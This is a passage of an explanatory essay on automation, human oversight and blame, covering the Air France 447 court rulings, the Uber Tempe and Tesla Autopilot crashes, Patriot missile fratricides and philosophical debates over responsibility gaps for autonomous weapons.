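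The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to use radio beacons, the older method that the flight management computer had largely replaced, and none had practised it recently. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon, but they had difficulty afterwards, when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Seven of the 16 missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, by at least two nautical miles. Only one completed the exercise without making any of the errors the researchers counted.

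In the third test, Casner and colleagues secretly turned off the system that alerts pilots to faulty instruments, then introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left assigned path or triggered stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
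| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The simulated airspeed fault resembles the one on flight 447. All but one of the pilots followed the false reading until the control column shook, which on a 747 warns of an approaching stall. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half set off the warning no more than twice, while the others set it off between 4 and 13 times. They could at least work out what was wrong, although the copilot had been told not to help them. The crew of flight 447 faced a real emergency at night, and the simulator could not reproduce their fear.

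The study shows that these pilots' cognitive skills were weaker than their handling skills, but it does not by itself show that automation had weakened them. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, and no comparison group had kept flying without automation. Loss of skill is still a plausible explanation. All 16 pilots said they had once had considerable training in navigating by beacon, and Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had stopped flying for four months kept their handling skills but lost much of their cognitive skill.

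The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on and about 7% when they flew with only the basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their cognitive skills, while those who do not follow it lose them. But the correlations could also arise because some pilots are less attentive in general, both when supervising a computer and when dealing with a fault, and correlations among 16 people are imprecise.

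Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues think the practice may have covered only a few familiar failures. If so, the simulator exercise that the crew of flight 447 had completed may not have prepared them to recognise the problem when it appeared unexpectedly during the flight.

### More automation, better routine and worse recovery

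One accident and 16 pilots are too few to establish how automation usually affects performance. The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend against its critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The experiments compared systems with different degrees of automation (DOA). At a higher degree, the machine does more of a given function or takes over later ones, such as choosing an action. The "lumberjack effect", named for the way a taller tree falls further, is the idea that people perform better with more automation while it works but worse when it fails.

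For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of people's results. They used Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1 and, if there are no ties, equals the share of pairs in which the two orders agree minus the share in which they disagree. While the automation worked, the average for performance was 0.51. Without ties, that would mean more automation went with better results in about three pairs out of four. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, which would mean more automation went with worse results in about two pairs out of three. Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation, with an average of −0.29. People reported somewhat less workload, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

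These figures measure how consistently the results ran in one direction, not how large the differences were. A tau of −0.34 could result whether people took a second longer to recover or failed to recover at all. The meta-analysis also found that harm was most likely when a system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. An autopilot selects actions and also carries them out.

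Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 experiments were reasonably chosen but doubt that such predictions hold for complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested the prediction with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the prediction. The disagreement matters for aviation because most participants in the laboratory experiments were novices, while airline pilots are trained professionals. Until more studies use experts in realistic conditions, the lumberjack effect is a good reason to test how crews recover from a failure, but it can't reliably predict how badly they will do.

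### How much of aviation's safety is due to automation

Airline travel became much safer as automation spread. The rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen by more than a factor of ten since the early years of the jet airliner. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, airlines trained crews in better simulators, and crash investigations led to new rules. Because these changes overlapped and no airline kept flying the old way for comparison, nobody can say precisely how much of the improvement came from automation.

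Automation deserves some of the credit. An autopilot holds altitude for hours without getting tired, and even in the small test by Casner and colleagues, the aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude less often with the autopilot on. Systems that warn pilots about high ground or nearby aircraft and leave the response to them also deserve credit, although they do little to reduce the pilot's involvement.

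Automation can make flying much safer overall even if some hand-backs are dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that hand-flown aircraft have 10 fatal accidents in ten million flights. With automation there are only 2 from ordinary causes, but on 100 of the flights the autopilot hands back control unexpectedly. Automation is still safer if fewer than 8 of those hand-backs end in a crash. If 3 do, there are 5 fatal accidents instead of 10. Accident reports alone give a poor picture of automation's value because they cover the 3 hand-back crashes but not the 8 crashes that automation prevented. The overall gain does not excuse an airline for those 3, since better training or a clearer warning might prevent them without giving up the autopilot.

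### Two courts and one chain of causes

The dispute over who was to blame lasted far longer than the investigation. French prosecutors charged both Air France and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter. Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) explains that, for a conviction, they had to prove that the companies were negligent and that this negligence caused the crash. Both companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

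In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they appealed the acquittal. On 21 May 2026, after an eight-week trial the previous autumn, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*. It found that Airbus had underestimated the problems with the speed sensors and had not properly informed the airlines' crews, and that Air France had failed in its duty to train its pilots.

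The two courts agreed that the companies had made mistakes but disagreed about whether the pilots' actions broke the link between those mistakes and the deaths. The aircraft could still fly when the autopilot disconnected, but the appeal court rejected the view that the crew's handling caused the crash and the companies' failings only came before it. The appeal court's presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". By her reasoning, poor information and training led to the crash partly by confusing the crew.

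It is hard to show that better training would have changed what this crew did. In the simulator study, pilots who reported practising with confusing instruments did no better, so it is harder to be sure that another exercise would have saved the flight. But if their practice was too narrow, the fault lies with the training and so with the people who designed it. Lawyers for the victims' families made a similar argument about flight 447, saying that both companies knew of the sensor problem and that the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude.

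"Solely and entirely responsible" refers to legal responsibility, so it does not contradict BEA's finding on the cause, that the pilots' inputs put the aircraft into a stall. The ruling rejects the idea that the last people to touch the controls must bear the legal blame, and so keeps the crew from becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It blames no other individual. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum for corporate manslaughter and equal to a few minutes of either company's revenue. Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died in the crash and who heads an association of Brazilian families, was outraged that no executive had been held accountable.

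Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. The court appears not to have ruled by early October 2026. It reviews how judges have applied the law, so the argument there will be about the legal test for causation, not what happened in the cockpit.

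## Two car crashes: the driver as monitor

The crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact. A driver supervising a car may have two seconds, after weeks in which the car has driven well by itself. In fatal crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, the drivers were attending to their phones while the car drove. The companies behind the two cars faced very different legal outcomes.

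### What the software detected in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB investigates accidents without assigning fault.

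The car was travelling at about 44 mph. It had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software predicted an object's path partly from its type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. As the table shows, it reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road.

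| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
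| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its human operators to watch for such pedestrians and the operators routinely encountered them.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and only very hard braking could have prevented a collision. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alarm alerted the operator. After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. Hard braking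 could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system on. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems before Uber resumed testing in December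 2018.

### The operator and the company

That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the only protection against software mistakes. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. According to the NTSB's analysis of the video, the car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards where she had put her phone. One of these looks, on the same stretch of road a lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final look began six seconds before impact and lasted five, and she started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg.

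Her streaming account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). A second person could have spotted Herzberg and might have discouraged Vasquez from using her phone.

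Uber's cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. The Uber unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

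The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber later returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

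### Why people stop watching

The NTSB cites research that found automation complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People miss more failures when a system rarely fails, and they are more complacent in complex tasks than in simple ones. Attention also fades with time. Vasquez spent 39 minutes on public roads, longer than the half hour Bainbridge gives as the limit for watching a display on which almost nothing happens.

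Experience can make the problem worse. Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the car driving itself. Suppose, for illustration, that such a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. The chance of encountering none in 73 loops, or about 818 miles, is roughly 92%, so most operators who stopped watching would finish all 73 without any sign that their inattention mattered. But if Uber's 40 cars in Tempe each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would make a dangerous mistake every two and a half days on average. An employer can therefore see a risk in its pooled records that few individual operators would notice.

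The video of Vasquez measures a driver's attention under automation unusually precisely, but it covers one person on one evening, and nobody recorded how often she looked at her phone when driving manually. The cases of the 18 other operators suggest that her behaviour was not unique, but they don't show how common it was, because Uber usually checked only after someone had reported a violation and kept records only of checks that found one.

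Vasquez began streaming before the car reached a public road, so fading attention after half an hour of monotony cannot fully explain what she did either. Earlier uneventful trips may have persuaded her that streaming was safe. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" but also describes the 26.5-second look as deliberate.

### A guilty plea in Arizona

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so a prosecutor from another county, the Yavapai County Attorney, reviewed the case. In March 2019 that office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). It also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune,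 2019).

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. According to KTNV, the plea agreement meant the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her failures against the company's.

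### A divided verdict in Florida

In the Key Largo crash, on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his own Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Cars with this degree of automation can steer and respond to slowing traffic, but the driver has to monitor them constantly. McGee bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. According to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

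In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% with McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*, Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Compensation made up $42.6 million of the $243 million total, and the rest was meant to punish Tesla.

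Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. ifeng reports that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on the $42.6 million, that limit would be about $128 million. In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had enough evidence that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness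 caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

### How much driver assistance helps

Neither crash is a reason to give up driver assistance, which the NTSB has urged carmakers to install since 1995. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American highways in 2018, that the large majority of these deaths could be directly linked to human error, and that automation and collision avoidance could prevent many crashes. The death toll shows how much there is to gain, but it doesn't measure what any system has achieved. It also leaves out the crashes that human drivers avoid every day, which an automated system would have to avoid too.

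The case is strongest for emergency braking, which acts only when the driver has failed to. The driver still has to steer and control the speed, and so has less opportunity to stop paying attention. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for safety, a similar Volvo travelling at up to 37 mph avoided hitting an adult crossing its path. Track tests and simulations can establish that a system works under chosen conditions, but measuring how many crashes it prevents requires data from ordinary roads.

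A system that takes over the driving needs a stricter test, because it can also cause crashes by making the driver less attentive. The natural measure is its crash rate per mile compared with the rate for similar driving without it. That comparison is easy to get wrong. If drivers mostly use the system on motorways in good weather, its crash rate will be low even if it adds nothing to safety. In test cars, human operators also prevent some of the crashes that the software would have caused, so the crash rate reflects the combined performance of operator and software.

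From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. Without the mileage, these figures don't give a crash rate, and being hit from behind doesn't prove that a car drove well. Google's test cars also had many rear-end collisions, perhaps because the drivers behind them didn't expect them to drive so cautiously.

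Regulators did little to improve the data. The federal road safety agency asked developers of automated cars for voluntary safety reports but published no evaluation of them. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended making the reports compulsory and having the agency evaluate them.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person can become a "moral crumple zone" for an automated system, taking the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

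Elish, an anthropologist, develops the idea from two accidents. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the supply of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open, and water drained from the core. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

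The operators made a serious mistake based on wrong information. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Even so, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline two weeks later. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that only "human failures" had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

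Elish's other main case is flight 447. She wrote about it years before a French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France. She focused on American news reports, which emphasised the pilots' confusion and mentioned the known problem with the speed sensors much further down.

Several things shift blame towards the operator. Manufacturers and the press present automation as more reliable than people, so the person looks like the weak part when something goes wrong. American aviation regulations reinforce this impression by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators also certify the autopilot as a separate piece of equipment. If it disconnects as specified and gives the pilot the required time to take over, it officially worked, even if people are bad at taking over in that time. Because the certificate does not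 cover how pilot and autopilot work together, investigators can then find fault only with the pilot.

Timing and visibility also affect who gets blamed. Operators are present at the accident, whereas designers and managers made their decisions long before and elsewhere. After the Tempe crash, television stations repeatedly showed a clip of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Within about a week, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

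In Elish's account, operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could also have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which the machine did what its designers intended and the operator seemed able to intervene.

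The concept differs from a responsibility gap, in which no person meets the conditions for blame. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who explained why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a computer system that many people helped make. In such cases, people look for someone to blame, and the operator is the easiest to find. The operator then gets more than their share of the blame, while others who had as much control or more go unnoticed.

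### Did the drivers deserve the blame?

Much of what happened after the Tempe crash fits Elish's account. Uber decided to use one operator, hold off emergency braking and switch off Volvo's system, yet only the operator faced a criminal charge. But Elish's definition requires that the person had limited control, which fits Vasquez less well. The operators at Three Mile Island had no direct reading of the water level, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal. Her training lasted at least three weeks and prepared operators for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had told operators not to use phones, and she had agreed to a job that was mainly watching.

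*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds, so an instant response was not necessary. Perhaps nobody can stay fully alert through hours of uneventful driving, and it would be unfair to punish someone for a lapse that almost everyone would have. But leaving a phone in a bag is much easier than staying alert. Vasquez could control whether she did that, so she deserved some blame even if she could not have stayed fully alert.

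That does not excuse Uber, because one party's blame does not reduce another's. The company had already caught operators using phones, so it could foresee that some of them would be looking away when the software failed. It also removed other protections that might have saved Herzberg. Vasquez was a crumple zone to the extent that people treated her fault as the whole explanation. The prosecutor's decision did not treat it that way, since a company can behave badly without committing a crime, and Uber did settle with the family. Still, the only public finding of guilt was against Vasquez, who had the least say over how the car worked.

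The Florida jury avoided this outcome without excusing the driver. McGee had also stopped watching the road because of a phone, and Tesla argued that he deserved all the blame, but the jury assigned him two thirds. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, whereas a criminal court has to decide each defendant's guilt separately and can't consider a company that prosecutors have not charged.

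The objection that a driver accepted a duty also depends on what the driver believed about the car. Elish quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying in 2015 that the company's steering software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off". He also insisted that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible. A driver who hears both messages may accept the duty but underestimate how much attention it takes. If Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot, as the plaintiffs claim, the company helped cause the neglect it now blames him for. If it did not, his case looks more like that of any driver who takes his eyes off the road.

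*Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' association told the appeals court the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, according to *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026). The manufacturers' argument has merit if no reasonable design could have kept McGee's attention on the road or stopped the car in time. But Uber's later changes show that a company can monitor where a driver is looking, and companies can predict that some drivers will look away from the road when a car seems to drive itself. The jury's division of responsibility will stand if the court only reduces the punitive damages, but McGee will bear all the responsibility if the court accepts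 Tesla's account of the cause.

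## Autonomous weapons: who answers for a machine's decision

Early in the Iraq war of 2003, American soldiers shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The soldiers could not see the jet directly, as the operator in Tempe could have seen Elaine Herzberg by looking up. Their radar screen showed it as a missile flying straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

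The soldiers were running a Patriot battery, which uses a radar and launchers to defend an area against aircraft and missiles. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quotes the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers the Patriot in its automatic mode.

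### What the Patriot crews approved

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun to descend when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered an electronic challenge called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The Tornado's descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq.

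A correct reply to the battery's challenge would have saved the Tornado, but the aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that set off no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they also lacked the wider airspace picture that might have shown them the jet was friendly.

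The crew fired at the Tornado within the rules for self-defence. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

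Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars*, by Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how they tried to get one. They left batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but kept the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know, or forgot, that the first ready launcher would fire automatically. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, on 2 April 2003 according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

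An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought that the reprimand was unwarranted, that the board was judging with hindsight, and that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Nobody approved the shot at the F/A-18, while the operators who fired on the Tornado did approve theirs and so were, strictly, humans in the loop. But almost everything they knew about the object came from the system whose output they were supposed to check. American air defence had long required "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In practice, developers and users considered the requirement met if someone was sitting at the console.

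The crews also had little idea how often the system was wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms. If, for illustration, it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been false. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that two of the 11 actual engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft.

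### The argument for a responsibility gap

Engineers wrote the Patriot's criteria, so someone could at least have known what they were. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias asked what happens when a machine learns its own. Whoever makes or runs an ordinary machine can know how it will behave, and so can fairly answer for it. A learning machine changes its rules with experience, until nobody can fully predict or control what it does. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and drew a conclusion about war from it. Together the two arguments run as follows:

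1. A person deserves blame for a killing only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Autonomous weapons will carry out some killings that no person could control or foresee.
3. A machine cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for those killings.
5. It is wrong to wage war with a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

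Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. If the programmers warned the buyers that the system could choose wrongly, the buyers accepted the risk. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Sparrow thinks punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

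Modern machine learning makes it easier to believe that some failures are unforeseeable. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a system trained on large amounts of data forms its own patterns, and neither users nor developers may be able to tell how it turns an input into an output. If such a system only flags threats, a person can see on video that a flagged man is unarmed and decide not to fire. If the system also fires, its users can't rule out such a mistake in advance, because they don't know which mistakes it is prone to.

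In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher focused on what the public wants rather than what people deserve. He argued that people who have suffered a serious wrong look for a culprit to punish, and that robots will increasingly cause harms for which no suitable culprit exists. Compensation does not satisfy the desire to punish. One danger he saw was scapegoating, which is also how an operator becomes a moral crumple zone.

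Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argued that AI can create gaps in four kinds of responsibility, of which blame is only one. The table applies these four gaps to the Patriot, using examples in the right-hand column that are not from the paper.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible example from the Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or punishment | No one faced discipline for the Tornado |
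| Moral accountability | People who understand and can explain what they did | The tactical director gave an order whose effect he did not grasp |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | The Defense Science Board's full report is secret |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to act on it | Tests had revealed misclassification, but the Army did not train crews to expect it |

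Separating the gaps is useful because they need different remedies. Publishing a report on an accident would help citizens understand it but would not make anyone culpable. Better training might prevent further accidents, but it would not settle who deserves blame for one that has already happened.

### Who could answer after all

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a superior can be responsible for a harm by virtue of being in command, even if a subordinate or a machine makes the final choice. A commander who can decide whether to send the weapon has control over whether it does harm. The same reasoning applies to older weapons such as landmines. Someone who lays a landmine can't know who will step on it, but is still generally held responsible for the harm.

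This reply works best when the commander knows the weapon is risky. It is weaker when the weapon has passed every reasonable test and then fails in a way nobody imagined. The commander still controlled whether to send it but could not have foreseen the killing, and under the argument for a gap, blame requires both control and foresight.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm grants that military robots and automated cars have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but says they exercise it in collaboration with people who start, supervise and manage them. He objects that picturing a machine as acting alone makes it seem as if people have lost control. In his view, these people are responsible according to their roles. If so, far fewer killings would be outside any person's control, though some still could be.

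The Patriot fits Nyholm's description well. Hawley traces the two accidents to decisions made years earlier by concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Many people each bore a small share of the responsibility, and most of them could say that their own decision was reasonable and that someone else should have caught the problem. The idea of collaborative agency identifies the group that should answer for the accidents, but it does not settle how to divide the blame within that group.

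In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices rather than one fixed test of control and foresight, and that these practices can cover new kinds of agent, including machines to some extent. People can demand an explanation, correct a faulty system or withdraw it from use. Tigard is right that blame is not the only way to respond to harm. But the family of a dead airman may want more than a corrected system, and Danaher was worried about this wish.

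In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs puts the burden of proof on those who fear such gaps. He argues that they have not made clear when a gap arises, so the claim about unforeseeable killings needs more support. He also disputes Sparrow's requirement that someone must be able to answer for every death in war, and finds the worry about bad consequences overstated. On this view, using the weapon is not necessarily wrong even if nobody deserves blame for some killings.

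The Patriot accidents do not prove that responsibility gaps exist. The lack of punishment is weak evidence that nobody deserved any, since an institution may have its own reasons for not investigating higher up the chain of command. Matthias's argument is stronger for a weapon that learns, whose makers tested it honestly and whose commander used it with care. If that weapon kills the wrong person, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The remaining dispute is whether such a death differs morally from one caused by a hidden flaw in an ordinary shell, and Sparrow needs a reason to think that it does.

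Devitt suggests settling responsibility before the fighting starts. She bases her proposal on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides what doctors should do once the patient can no longer choose. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon after working with it at length in exercises and simulations. Designers could slow down a fast system in simulation to give people time to reason about each choice. The commander who authorised the directive would answer for what the weapon did. As with Bainbridge's simulators, this approach is weakest in situations nobody foresaw. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

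### Tracking and tracing

The replies mostly concern who can take the blame once a weapon exists. A different response is to design weapons, and the organisations around them, so that no responsibility gap arises. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's version of meaningful human control, set out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), has this purpose. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues restate its two conditions in *Meaningful human control* (2021).

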